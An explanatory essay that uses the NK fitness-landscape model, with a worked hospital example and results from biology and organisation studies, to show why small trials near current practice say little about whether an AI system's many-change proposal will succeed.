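# How to judge AI proposals far from current practice when small trials mislead

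## What is the overseer's problem, and how does the NK model describe it?

An AI system that helps run an organisation may propose changing many of its working methods at once. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to adopt the proposal, such as a manager, a board or a regulator. Overseers usually judge by how small changes have turned out so far, but if the methods depend on one another, those results may be a poor guide to the whole proposal. The NK model is a simple mathematical model of this kind of situation. Biologists devised it in the 1980s to study evolution, and since the 1990s researchers on organisations have used it to study how firms search for better ways of working.

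Imagine a hospital that performs planned surgery. Each surgeon has fixed days in the operating theatre, each ward has its own nurses, and patients come in the evening before their operation. An AI system proposes to pool theatre time among all the surgeons, move nurses between wards according to the day's load, and admit patients on the morning of surgery. The hospital has already tried each change separately. Pooling theatre time alone sent patients to wards that were short of nurses that day. Moving nurses while the surgeons kept their fixed days gained little, because the load hardly varied, and the nurses lost their familiarity with a ward. Morning admission alone delayed the first operation of the day. The hospital reversed each change. The argument for the proposal is that the three changes only work together. This may be true, and the failure of the separate trials does not refute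 it, but if it is false, adopting the proposal would disrupt all the hospital's surgery at once.

### Configurations, peaks and jumps

In the standard NK model, every choice has two settings, 0 and 1. For the hospital, 0 is the present arrangement and 1 is the alternative. A configuration is one complete set of choices, written here in the order theatre time, nurses, admission. Current practice, the configuration in use when the proposal arrives, is 000. The proposal is 111, and 100 is the hospital with pooled theatre time and nothing else changed. The distance between two configurations is the number of choices in which they differ, so 100 is at distance 1 from current practice and 111 is at distance 3. With N choices there are 2^N configurations. The hospital has eight, but an organisation with twenty choices has more than a million and could never try them all.

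A performance landscape, which biologists call a fitness landscape, assigns a performance value to every configuration. Local search means trying one change at a time, or very few, and keeping those that improve performance. It ends at a local peak, a configuration that no single change improves but that may perform well below the best one. A long jump instead changes many choices at once, enough that current performance no longer predicts the result. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, explained the idea with a walk in the Alps. The altitude a metre to one side is almost the same as where you started, but the altitude fifty kilometres away is essentially unrelated to it.

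### The formula

In the version that Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, set out, the performance P of a configuration x is the mean of N contributions, one for each choice:

P(x) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Each choice's contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of K other choices. Those K + 1 settings can combine in 2^(K+1) ways, so each choice has a table with that many entries, and the modeller fills each entry with a random number between 0 and 1. Kauffman and Weinberger used random numbers because they assumed that the interactions were too complex to describe one by one, and that random numbers would reproduce their statistical features. Each landscape is therefore one random draw, and most of the model's results are averages over landscapes with the same N and K. These averages describe what is typical for a given degree of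 interdependence, but they cannot establish what will happen in a particular hospital.

At K = 0 the choices are independent, so each has a better and a worse setting regardless of the others. A single change moves performance by at most 1/N. Local search from any starting point reaches the only peak, which is the best configuration. An overseer could then test the parts of a proposal separately and add up the effects.

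At K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every choice. Changing one choice then replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so the new performance is unrelated to the old. A configuration is a local peak if it performs better than all N of its neighbours, the configurations that differ from it in one choice. The probability of this is 1/(N + 1). Kauffman and Levin used this to derive the expected number of peaks, 2^N/(N + 1), which is two when N is 3 and about 50,000 when N is 20.

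Between these extremes, the number of peaks rises steeply with K. In landscapes with N = 16, Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. A landscape with many local peaks because choices interact is called rugged. Local search also ends lower on rugged landscapes. With N = 96, it stopped at an average performance of 0.71 when K was 2 and 0.58 when K was at its maximum, compared with a mean of 0.5 across all configurations. (A little interdependence does no harm, since the figure was 0.66 at K = 0.) An organisation with strongly interacting methods that has improved itself step by step has therefore probably stopped well below the best it could do. This is the reason to take distant proposals seriously, but the same interactions make them hard to judge.

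### One proposal in two worlds

The hospital's three choices all affect one another, so N = 3 and K = 2. Suppose the eight configurations perform as follows in two possible worlds, A and B. The overseer does not know which world is real.

| Configuration | Distance from current practice | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (current practice) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
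| 001 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 110 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 101 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 011 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 111 (the AI's proposal) | 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

In World A, current practice (000) is a local peak because its neighbours 100, 010 and 001 all perform below its 0.60. The proposal (111) is also a local peak because its neighbours 110, 101 and 011 all perform below its 0.90. These six neighbours are the only other configurations, so there are no other peaks. In World B, the proposal is the worst of the eight configurations and current practice is the only peak.

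Each value is the mean of three contributions. The 0.60 of current practice might be the mean of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60. The proposal's 0.90 in World A might be the mean of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and its 0.20 in World B the mean of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. Because K is N − 1, the table entries used for 111 are used for no other configuration, so the two worlds can differ there and agree everywhere else. If K were 0, the effects of the changes would add up. The three single changes lower performance by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, so together they would lower it by 0.30, and 111 would have to perform at 0.30 instead of 0.90 in World A or 0.20 in World B.

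Adopting the proposal gains 0.30 in World A and loses 0.40 in World B. An overseer who could only adopt or reject it, and who gave equal weight to gains and losses of the same size, should adopt it only if the probability of World A were above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. However, it is difficult to find a basis for estimating the probability of World A.

The example is extreme in that K is at its maximum. Even a single change is then a long jump in the strict sense, because performance before it does not predict performance after it. In larger landscapes with a moderate K, current performance helps predict the performance of nearby configurations, but less so as distance grows.

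### From biology to organisations

The image of the landscape is older than the NK model. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, traces it to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who saw in 1932 that when the effect of one gene depends on others, where a population starts can affect which combination of genes it evolves towards. Stuart Kauffman wanted a family of landscapes whose ruggedness he could adjust with a single parameter, K. He and Weinberger applied the model to antibodies, which improve their fit to an invading substance through a series of mutations. Experiments had put the number of mutations at six to eight. The model needed a K of about 40 to match that number, meaning that the contribution of each building block in the relevant part of the antibody would depend on about 40 others.

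Kauffman and Weinberger's own small example also has N = 3, K = 2 and two local peaks, 100 with a score of 0.83 and 111 with a score of 0.70. The search starts at 000, which scores 0.47. If it tries changing the first choice first, it goes straight to 0.83 and stops there. If it starts with the third choice, it finds a small improvement, then another, and ends at 0.70. It accepts only improvements in both cases, so the order of the trials decides the result.

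Daniel Levinthal brought the model to the study of organisations in 1997 with *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*. In his simulations, an organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect because the starting position influences which peak it reaches through local search. In World A, for example, a hospital that opened with 110 and always took the best single change would reach 111 in one step, while one that opened with 000 would stay there. Levinthal also found that tightly coupled organisations, whose attributes interact strongly, often failed when their environment changed, and that successful "reorientations" were strongly associated with their survival. Loosely coupled organisations could adapt locally and showed no such association. Because the finding concerns reorientations that succeeded, it gives an overseer a reason to consider large changes but doesn't show that a given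 one will work.

Researchers still use the model in much the same form. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), a hundred simulated firms each make 48 yes-or-no decisions and improve them one at a time, and a firm at a local peak may learn from others. In *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), firms likewise imitate only when no local change helps. We can infer from this research on firms that a proposal from an AI system could play a similar part for an organisation that single changes no longer improve. The formula does not depend on who drew up a proposal, so the model's implications about landscapes should hold for an AI system's proposals too. The formula does not cover how the AI system arrived at its proposal or how much better than a random jump the proposal is likely to be.

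### A related model of joint work by humans and AI

*When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) borrows the notation of the NK model to study the order in which a human and an AI system should work on a task. Each makes a series of decisions, which are either adequate (1) or inadequate (0). The next decision is a 1 if a weighted average of the last K decisions is at least 0.5, and otherwise a 0. The simulated human gives recent decisions more weight, while the simulated AI weights them all equally. After the series 1, 1, 0, 0, with K = 4, the human's average is 0.3, so its next decision is a 0, while the AI's average is 0.5, so its next decision is a 1. When one agent follows the other, it inherits some of the other's decisions as its starting history.

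The best results came when the AI followed a human who had performed well. The average for that order exceeded the maximum for the opposite order. Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that the core of this result follows from the updating rule, since an agent that weights a good history equally will tend to prolong it. They also tested statistical models on 33,860 company mergers and acquisitions, fitting them to the earlier half and predicting share-price reactions in the later half. Nine of the ten models that started from an expert's choice of variables did better than a model that began with a broad machine search. However, only three of the ten comparisons were statistically significant by conventional standards, and no model beat the simple forecast that the past average would continue.

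The paper is relevant to how humans and AI systems should divide their work, but it has little bearing on distant proposals. It states that the usual distinction between local and distant search "has no direct counterpart" in its model. The agents make their decisions in sequence and never revisit them, so no agent replaces one complete configuration with another. K measures how far back an agent's memory reaches. Performance is the share of 1s, so there is one best outcome and there are no local peaks. The model therefore cannot represent a choice like the hospital's between staying at 000 and moving to 111.

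### What an overseer can draw on

Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, distinguish two ways of evaluating a change. In on-line evaluation, the organisation has to implement the change to learn its value, and goes back if performance falls. In off-line evaluation, it judges the change first, using, for example, reasoning, computer models, structured experiments or prototypes, and implements only what looks better. The overseer has to evaluate off-line, but under harder conditions than in their simulation, where off-line evaluation covers one choice at a time and makes no mistakes. Levinthal and Posen note that real off-line evaluation may well be imperfect. They also separate the risk that the new state is worse from the risk that changing does damage. The basic NK formula covers only the first risk. Moving from 000 to 111 causes no disruption in the formula, whereas a real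 hospital would have to retrain staff and rebook patients.

The hospital's overseer already has some nearby results, from 100, 010 and 001. A model of the problem, such as a computer simulation of how patients move through theatres and wards, can give an estimate for 111 that is as good as the model's account of the interactions. Expert judgement might come from surgeons and nurse managers who have seen similar arrangements elsewhere, or from a second AI system. An evaluator is any person, model or procedure that scores a proposal before it is adopted. The overseer can also make narrower, direct checks, such as whether enough nurses are qualified to work on several wards or whether the new rosters stay within the legal limits on working hours, without judging the proposal as a whole.

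The hospital has already tried parts of 111 separately, but it can still try all three changes together. It could run a pilot, which is a trial on a limited scale, in one surgical specialty for three months. If the hospital is free to stop afterwards, the pilot also gives it a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later step in an investment once more is known. But if the specialty still shares theatres and nurses with the rest of the hospital, which has kept its old methods, it is not really running 111.

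## Why do small trials near current practice say little about a distant proposal?

A natural forecast for the hospital's whole proposal subtracts the losses in the three separate trials from current performance, which gives 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.30. An overseer who relied on this forecast would reject the proposal in both worlds, although it performs at 0.90 in World A.

### Adding up single changes

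Biologists use the same sum to measure how genes interact. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, call it the additive null model. It gives the performance a combination would have if its parts did not affect one another, and the interaction is the real performance minus this sum. For pooled theatre time and mobile nurses (110), the sum is 0.35 and real performance is 0.40, so the interaction is +0.05. The other two pairs have interactions of +0.03 (101) and −0.05 (011). If the hospital also tried the pairs and added their interactions to the forecast, it would predict 0.33 for the proposal. The difference between 0.33 and the proposal's real performance is the three-way interaction, which is +0.57 in World A and −0.13 in World B. (Pahujani and Krug's formula has the opposite sign.) The three-way interaction appears only when all three changes are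 in place, so no trial of one or two changes can show which world the hospital is in.

Adding up the effects of single changes is also biased at a local peak. Every single change lowers performance there, so any sum of these effects is a loss too. An overseer who relied on such sums would reject every distant proposal, even the best configuration on the landscape. The failed trials show that the hospital is on a peak, but not how high the other peaks are.

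*Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2013) distinguishes interactions that only change the size of an effect from those that reverse its direction. Without reversals, a landscape has a single peak, and local search will find it. World A has reversals, since morning admission lowers performance by 0.05 in the present hospital but raises it by 0.50 once the other two changes are in place.

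With 20 choices there are 2^20 − 21 possible interactions, more than a million. Pahujani and Krug point out that the number of interactions, plus the single effects and the starting performance, equals the number of configurations. In the worst case, measuring every interaction therefore takes as much work as trying every configuration. A moderate K makes this easier, because no interaction involves more than K + 1 choices. For N = 20 and K = 4, the modeller fills 20 tables with 32 entries each. These 640 numbers determine the whole landscape, but trials of single changes measure only 20 effects.

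A forecaster can predict the effects of combined changes well while knowing little about how the changes interact, because that success may come almost entirely from predicting the sum of the separate effects. In *BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that predict the effects of changes to DNA, a model called NTv3 was tested on a panel of 110 genes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the measured effects of single mutations and 0.50 with those of double mutations. After the two single effects were subtracted, the correlation with the remaining interaction was only 0.05. Interactions can be partly predicted, since another model, AlphaGenome, reached a correlation of 0.26 on them in a different test with 68,026 pairs of mutations.

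*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) offers a simple check for models that predict what happens when researchers alter two genes at once. It splits each prediction into the sum of the measured single effects and an interaction that the model has to extrapolate. An overseer could do the same with an AI system's forecast. If the system predicts 0.90 for the hospital, the single trials account for 0.30. The other 0.60 is an interaction that nobody has measured, so that much of the forecast depends on the system's account of how the changes interact. The forecast could still be right, as it would be in World A.

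### How predictability falls with distance

The hospital is an extreme case because K is at its maximum. For smaller K, we can calculate how fast current performance loses its value as a guide. Take one of the N contributions. It depends on K + 1 choices, and it stays the same if the proposal leaves all of them alone. Otherwise the model replaces it with a new random number. If C(n, d) is the number of ways to pick d items from n, a proposal can change d of the N choices in C(N, d) ways, and C(N − K − 1, d) of these leave the contribution untouched. For d changes picked at random, the probability that it survives is therefore:

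ρ(d) = C(N − K − 1, d) / C(N, d)

This is also the correlation between performance before and after the changes, because the surviving contributions stay the same and the new ones are unrelated to the old. With N = 20 and K = 4, the correlation is 0.75 after one change, 0.19 after five and 0.02 after ten. With K = 0, it is still 0.50 after ten.

Campos, Adami and Wilke derived the formula by this reasoning in *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes*, and Neidhart and colleagues also use it. Both papers count a choice among its own partners, so their K or k is K + 1 here. *Epistasis and constraints in fitness landscapes* (2015) gives an equivalent expression with the usual K. Some older publications use a different formula, which Campos and colleagues showed to be wrong. Altenberg's handbook entry gives that incorrect formula for landscapes where each choice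 interacts with randomly selected others, and it would give 0.23 instead of 0.19 after five changes. The correct formula depends only on how many choices interact, not on which ones. The result is an average over many random landscapes, so a particular organisation may be more or less predictable.

The correlation also determines the expected performance after a random change. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) restates the mathematician Edward Weinberger's relation that expected performance after one change is ρ times current performance plus (1 − ρ) times 0.5, the average of all configurations. If an organisation with N = 20 and K = 4 performs at 0.70, its expected performance is 0.65 after one random change and, by the same reasoning, 0.54 after five and 0.50 after ten. An AI system presumably does not pick its changes at random, so its proposals may do better. But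 the organisation's present success is no reason to expect a good result from a proposal ten changes away.

Current performance is only part of what the overseer knows, since there are also the results of the single trials. At K = 0 they are all that is needed, because their sum is exactly right at any distance. For larger K, Campos and colleagues' reasoning extends to this case, although they did not consider it. The sum gets a contribution right if the proposal changes at most one of the K + 1 choices behind it, because current practice or a single trial has already produced that value. The share of contributions for which this holds is:

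q(d) = [C(N − K − 1, d) + (K + 1) · C(N − K − 1, d − 1)] / C(N, d)

If the proposal changes two or more of the choices behind a contribution, the sum adds error because it combines numbers unrelated to the contribution's new value. With this error included, the correlation between the sum and the proposal's real performance is q(d) divided by the square root of 1 + K(K + 1)d(d − 1) / (N(N − 1)). The table shows the results for N = 20, with perfectly accurate trials and a randomly chosen starting configuration.

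| Number of changes | Current performance as a guide, K = 0 | Current performance as a guide, K = 4 | Sum of single trials as a guide, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Small trials are a good guide to a proposal with two changes and a fair guide to one with five. At ten changes they are almost useless, because the proposal puts 85 per cent of the contributions in a state that no single trial has produced. The weight the overseer should give to local results depends on both K and the proposal's distance from current practice, and an organisation rarely knows its K.

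### Many peaks and short climbs

In the uncorrelated case (K = N − 1), which Kauffman and Levin took as their baseline, a landscape with 20 choices has about 50,000 peaks on average. The standard deviation is only about 150 by Pahujani and Krug's variance formula, so nearly every such landscape has close to 50,000 peaks.

Uphill walks on these landscapes are short. Suppose an organisation starts at the worst configuration and adopts the first improvement it finds. On average this takes it halfway up the ranking of all configurations, so only about half of its new neighbours are better still. Each further step halves that number again. Kauffman and Levin concluded that the walk lasts at most about log₂(D − 1) steps, where D is the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours that is a little over four steps, and doubling the neighbours adds only about one more. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK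 fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) gives an even shorter average of about ln N steps for large N, which would be three for N = 20. If the organisation always takes the best available change, the average is 1.72 steps.

The organisation's record would therefore show a few successes and then only failures. The organisation might conclude that it had run out of good ideas, but its record would look much the same at any of the 50,000 peaks. Kauffman and Levin also calculated that uphill steps from any one starting point can reach only a tiny fraction of the peaks.

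Real landscapes are probably less rugged than the uncorrelated model, in which every mutation replaces an organism's fitness with an unrelated number. Pahujani and Krug call that idea "bizarre", and *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) cites empirical studies in which the model overestimated ruggedness. At intermediate K, local search still becomes less likely to find the best peak as interactions increase. In *Complex Networks Analysis of Combinatorial Spaces*, Tomassini, Vérel and Ochoa (2012) ran a local search from every configuration of landscapes with up to 18 choices. Higher peaks tended to attract more starting points than lower ones, so the best peak was easier to find than any other single peak. But the share of starting points that led to it shrank quickly as K rose, because there were so many other peaks.

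Good configurations can also be far apart. In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, Chen and Tang (2025) proved that in large landscapes where K grows in proportion to N, the number of nearly optimal configurations grows exponentially with N, even counting only those that differ from one another in about half their choices. Close to the maximum, any path of small steps between distant configurations includes a drop in performance. But if K is a small enough fraction of N, there is very probably a path that stays at a given lower level. An organisation that can accept somewhat less than the best performance may then be able to make large changes through small steps without a period of poor performance.

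Pahujani and Krug give two biological cases that point in different directions. In one, researchers studied 15 of the mutations that distinguish the spike protein of the coronavirus's Omicron BA.1 variant from the original. They found that these mutations could occur in more than a trillion orders, but none improves the protein's binding to human cells at every step. They concluded that binding was the wrong measure of success, and that the variant spread because it evaded immunity. In the other, a study of nine positions in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli* found a very rugged landscape whose peaks were still easy to reach by successive improvements, so ruggedness alone does not prove that there is no gradual route.

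### Noise, timing and the wrong configuration

Local results can mislead because they are noisy, come too early or concern the wrong configuration. Repeating the same trials reduces only the noise. Suppose the hospital's monthly figure for pooled theatre time varies around its true value of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.06. In an unusually good month, the change could look as good as current practice. The average of nine independent months has a standard deviation of only 0.02, which makes that mistake very unlikely.

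A result comes too early if the organisation has not finished adapting. Suppose the AI system had proposed 110 and World A were real. The hospital would perform at 0.40, and an overseer who judged the proposal then would return to the previous arrangement, which performed at 0.60. One further change would have raised performance to 0.90, but running 110 for more months would only have confirmed the 0.40.

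Levinthal and Posen simulated this problem with firms that compete while they are still improving. Each of 200 firms makes 20 choices, ten in each of two linked areas, such as research and marketing. How much a choice contributes to performance depends on five other choices in its own area and about two in the other. The firms start with random choices and search locally for improvements for 100 periods. In each period, a firm's probability of survival is its performance divided by that of the best firm, raised to a power that sets the strength of selection. Weak selection removes about half the firms over the whole run, and strong selection about 95 per cent. The simulation has no measurement error, so any mistakes come from judging firms before they have finished improving.

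Each firm follows one of four strategies. Baseline firms learn a change's effect only by implementing it, while the others judge it beforehand. Integrated firms consider the effect on the whole firm. Parallel firms let each area judge changes by its own results. Sequential firms work on only one area until period 30. Without selection, all four strategies reach an average performance of 0.69.

Levinthal and Posen counted a survivor as an error if it did not belong among the best firms by final performance. With strong selection, which kept one firm in twenty, the error rate was 65 per cent for integrated firms, 66 for parallel, 71 for baseline and 77 for sequential. Choosing at random would have been wrong 95 per cent of the time, so selecting on current performance helped somewhat, but most survivors were still errors. With weak selection, 39 per cent of the surviving baseline firms were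 errors, against about 49 per cent by chance.

Early performance was a poor guide to final performance. The correlation between performance in period 15 and in period 100 was 0.52 for integrated firms, 0.36 for baseline firms and 0.27 for sequential firms. (Levinthal and Posen describe the first figure as 52 per cent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.52 explains only 27 per cent.) The correlation was lowest for sequential firms because their early gains came from one area, and work on the second area then made much of that learning obsolete. Sequential firms did worse when they competed against baseline firms, although the two strategies were equally good in the long run.

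More data did not generally help. Levinthal and Posen based selection on 20 periods of past performance as well as present performance. Under strong selection, this raised the error rate by 4 to 9 per cent for three of the strategies, because old results understate how well a steadily improving firm performs now. Only the baseline firms benefited, by about 1 per cent, because their results go up and down as they try changes and reverse them, and averaging smooths this out. Selecting only once, in period 15, increased errors for every strategy.

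These errors may have reduced performance only slightly. After strong selection, the survivors' average final performance differed by at most 0.008 between any two strategies. A firm that just missed the top group counts as much toward the error rate as a very poor one. The firms also search only locally, so the simulation supports a claim about timing but does not measure the effect of distance.

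The main difficulty in judging the hospital's proposal is that the trials test the wrong configurations. Suppose the hospital gave all seven configurations other than 111 time to settle and measured them perfectly. The seven results would be the same in World A and World B, so they couldn't make either world more probable. An overseer who thought the two equally likely before the trials would still give World A a probability of 50 per cent, below the 57 per cent needed to justify adoption. To change that estimate, the overseer needs evidence about the three-way interaction, such as a trial of all three changes together or a sound model of how they affect one another.

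## How often does a random long jump succeed?

A random long jump is equally likely to land on any of an organisation's possible configurations, so its chance of success is the share of configurations that rank above current practice. If current practice is at the 90th percentile, one random jump in ten is an improvement, and at the 99th, one in a hundred is. Kauffman and Levin built a general law on this reasoning, which doesn't depend on the details of the landscape because it uses only ranks.

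### The law and its correction

Suppose an organisation makes one random jump after another, keeping the new configuration if it is better and returning to the old one if not. It starts at the median, where half of all configurations are better, so it needs two jumps on average to find an improvement. The successful jump is equally likely to land on any of the better configurations, which puts it on average halfway between the old rank and the top. Now only a quarter of configurations are better, and the expected wait is four jumps. After the next success it is eight, then sixteen. Since the wait doubles each time, Kauffman and Levin concluded that the number of improvements S after G jumps is:

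S = log₂ G

This gives ten improvements in 1,024 jumps. The true number is lower, as Krug and Jain, in *Breaking records in the evolutionary race*, pointed out. They treat each improvement as a record, like a record in athletics. If the organisation has seen n configurations, including the one it started with, each is equally likely to be the best of them. The probability that the latest one is the best is therefore 1/n. Adding these probabilities up gives the expected number of improvements in G jumps:

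1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(G + 1)

This sum grows as the natural logarithm of G. It is 6.5 for 1,024 jumps, and each doubling of the number of jumps adds about 0.69 improvements rather than one.

Kauffman and Levin mistakenly calculated the wait from the average landing point. If a success leaves 25 per cent of configurations better than the organisation's own, the next success takes four jumps on average, but if a luckier one leaves only 1 per cent, the next takes a hundred. Krug and Jain note that these lucky cases raise the average so much that the expected wait for the next success is infinite. The geometric mean is more useful, and by that measure the wait grows by a factor of about 2.7 after each success.

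With the correction, early success is still followed by long stagnation. *Evolution dynamics in terraced NK landscapes* reports simulations, some with K as high as 31, in which the rate of improvements fell in proportion to 1/time, as the theory of records predicts.

Trying many jumps at once does not change the pattern either. Suppose an AI system produced fifty random proposals in each round and the organisation could identify and adopt the best. The first round would probably take the organisation to about the 98th percentile. But the best proposal of round ten would have only about a one in ten chance of beating everything in the earlier rounds, and that chance would be the same with twenty or five hundred proposals a round.

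### Kauffman and Levin's tests

Kauffman and Levin first tested their law on simulated genetic networks of 50 and 100 genes. Each gene was on or off, depending on the state of two other genes. The aim was a network that would settle into a chosen pattern of activity, and a network's score was the share of its genes that matched the pattern. In every generation the simulation kept one copy of the best network so far and drastically altered all the others, by rewiring half the connections or changing a quarter of the entries in the rules that switched genes on and off. With 50 networks per generation, the average results were close to the predicted curve, which is log₂ G + 1 for large populations.

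This agreement is surprising, because the theory of records predicts only about five improvements in 100 generations, while the formula gives between seven and eight. One possible reason is that Kauffman and Levin plotted the mean generation at which each successive improvement arrived, so a run that ended before its seventh improvement was left out of the seventh mean. Leaving out the slow runs would make late improvements seem to come sooner than they do.

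Their scores give better support for the idea that a long jump is a fresh draw. In another set of experiments with 20 networks per generation, networks of 100 genes reached an average score of 0.61 after 10 generations and 0.67 after 100. By then each experiment had tried about 1,900 altered networks, and the long jumps had done about as well as coin tosses would. If you tossed a coin for every gene and repeated this 1,900 times, your best pattern would match about 67 of the 100 genes on average.

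The second test was the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through 100 cities. A long jump was a random rearrangement of the whole route. The number of improvements rose by about 0.8 each time the number of generations doubled, with slopes of 0.6 and 1.2 for the curves one standard deviation below and above the mean. Kauffman and Levin had predicted a slope of 1 and attributed the shortfall to approximations in their derivation. The corrected value of 0.69 is closer to the measured slope, but the spread includes both.

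### Small changes, medium changes and long jumps

Kauffman and Levin also used the 100-city problem to compare jumps of different sizes. The smallest change swapped the positions of two cities in the route. A search that made one swap at a time improved quickly and then stalled after about 60 steps. Searches that made two or three swaps at once kept finding improvements and slowed only slightly. Improvements came more slowly with four swaps at once than with three, and more slowly still with complete rearrangements.

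Their explanation is that a good route contains information, since most of its links are short. A change that keeps most of those links starts with an advantage that a complete rearrangement loses. But a search that changes too little soon runs out of options.

The comparison has a weakness, which is that it counts improvements and not how much shorter the route became. A search that makes many tiny gains can look better than one that makes a few large ones. Kauffman and Levin themselves argue that early in a search distant configurations offer larger gains than near ones, because near ones perform much like the starting point. The experiment is good evidence that long jumps become unproductive, but weaker evidence that three swaps are better than four. (How far it is best to search is a question that later researchers studied directly.)

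Based on these results, Kauffman and Levin divided search into three phases. At first the searcher is in an ordinary position, so half of all long jumps succeed, and they bring the largest gains. Then successful jumps become rare, and most improvements come from small changes. Once no small change helps, the searcher has to wait for a long jump that lands on the side of a higher hill, where it can climb again by small steps. They thought technology might develop in the same way. Soon after the first crude bicycle, it was easy to think of very different designs that would be better, but later even minor improvements became hard to make.

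Under the law, a jump succeeds only if it improves performance at once. As the last phase shows, a jump can also help by landing where single changes then lead to a higher peak. Suppose the hospital is at 000 in World A and jumps at random to one of the other seven configurations. Only 111 performs better than current practice, so the probability of an immediate improvement is one in seven. But if the hospital lands on 110, 101 or 011 and then makes the best single change, it also reaches 111, so four of the seven jumps end at 0.90. In World B, all seven lead back to 000.

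### Why the odds depend on how good current practice is

The law uses percentiles, but an overseer usually doesn't know the organisation's percentile. In the NK model, we can calculate it from performance. A random configuration's performance is the mean of N random numbers between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29/√N. With 20 choices, the standard deviation is 0.065. An organisation performing at 0.70 is three standard deviations above the mean, and only about one random configuration in 1,200 is better.

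More choices make the same performance harder to beat, because high and low contributions cancel out and random configurations score closer to 0.5. In Kauffman and Levin's genetic networks, the average score after 100 generations of long jumps was 0.88 with 20 genes, 0.77 with 50 and 0.67 with 100. A hospital with a hundred interdependent working methods is therefore less likely to improve through random reorganisation than one with twenty, if both already perform equally well.

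Greater interdependence makes a random long jump more likely to succeed, mainly because local search stops at a lower fitness on rugged landscapes. With N = 96 and K = 2, Kauffman and Weinberger's local searches ended at an average fitness of 0.71, and the probability that a random jump beats that is far less than one in a billion. With K at its maximum, the average was 0.58, and about one random jump in 300 beats it, so nearly all jumps still fail.

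### Levinthal's simulated organisations

Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* applied this contrast between local search and long jumps to organisations. Marios Bisilkas repeated part of the work in a later paper with the same main title and got very similar results. The simulation places 100 organisations at random on a landscape with N = 10, which has 1,024 configurations. An organisation that makes long jumps can consider any other configuration, however distant, but it moves only if the new one is better, as in local search.

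The simulation counts how many different configurations the organisations occupy in the end. These are Bisilkas's averages over 100 landscapes:

| Type of search | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | 1.0 | 4.5 | 25.1 |
| Long jumps | 1.5 | 2.7 | 13.2 |

At K = 5, long jumps cut the number of configurations organisations end up in by about half, because they let organisations move away from where they started. If the jumps continued long enough, all 100 organisations would reach the best configuration. Even at K = 0, they had not all done so by the end, because an organisation at the second-best configuration has only a 1 in 1,023 chance of reaching the best one on its next jump. The counts show how far organisations escape their starting positions, not how well they perform.

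Levinthal then looked at what happens when the environment changes, and found that successful reorientation was associated with survival only for tightly coupled organisations. The reasoning behind the long-jump law helps to explain why. Suppose a new rule makes evening admission much more expensive for a hospital. If the hospital's choices are independent, it switches to morning admission and leaves everything else alone. It loses nothing by searching locally, so its survival has little to do with whether it ever makes a large change.

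If the hospital's choices are interdependent, the new rule also changes which theatre schedule and which nursing arrangement work best. The old configuration may now be mediocre, and single changes may lead only to another mediocre peak nearby. But the hospital's fall in the ranking has improved the odds that a random jump will succeed. For an organisation that drops from the 99th percentile to the median, the odds rise from one in a hundred to one in two. Kauffman and Levin make the same point about evolution, where an extensive change of environment returns a species to an average position and long jumps become worthwhile again. They also describe milder changes that leave a former peak only third or fourth best among its neighbours, so that a few small steps are enough to recover.

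An overseer should therefore ask whether the organisation's circumstances have recently changed. A complete reorganisation is more likely to succeed in a hospital whose old methods have just stopped working than in one that has performed well for years in stable conditions.

Two features of these simulations make jumping look safer than it is. In the version Bisilkas describes, organisations know how a new configuration will perform before they move, so they can reject a bad one without adopting it. A hospital that had to adopt each configuration for three months to learn its value would need 256 years for 1,024 trials. The basic version also ignores rivals. When Bisilkas made performance depend on how similar other organisations were, an organisation could jump to a promising configuration and find that a competitor had moved there at the same time. Rivals could also make a jump more attractive,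 since an organisation with competitors on every neighbouring configuration could leave only by moving far away.

### From random jumps to an AI system's proposals

All these results concern blind jumps, in which the searcher picks a destination at random and only afterwards learns whether it is any good. An AI system selects its proposal from many alternatives, presumably because something in its data or its model of the organisation favours that one. The law gives the success rate of a proposer that knows nothing, so it does not predict how often an AI system's proposals succeed. That rate is still a reasonable starting point for an overseer who has no evidence yet that the AI system knows more.

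For the hospital, we can calculate this starting point from the NK model. With K at its maximum, the performance of 111 is the mean of three random numbers that no trial has revealed. The probability that it exceeds the 0.60 of current practice is 28 per cent, and the probability that it reaches 0.90 or more is below half of one per cent. Suppose the overseer is sure that the answer is either exactly 0.90 or exactly 0.20, as in our two worlds. The mean of three random numbers is four times as likely to fall close to 0.20 as close to 0.90, so World A, where the answer is 0.90, has a probability of 20 per cent, while adoption requires more than 57 per cent. An overseer who began by treating the two worlds as equally likely would be crediting the AI system with knowledge that it had not yet demonstrated.

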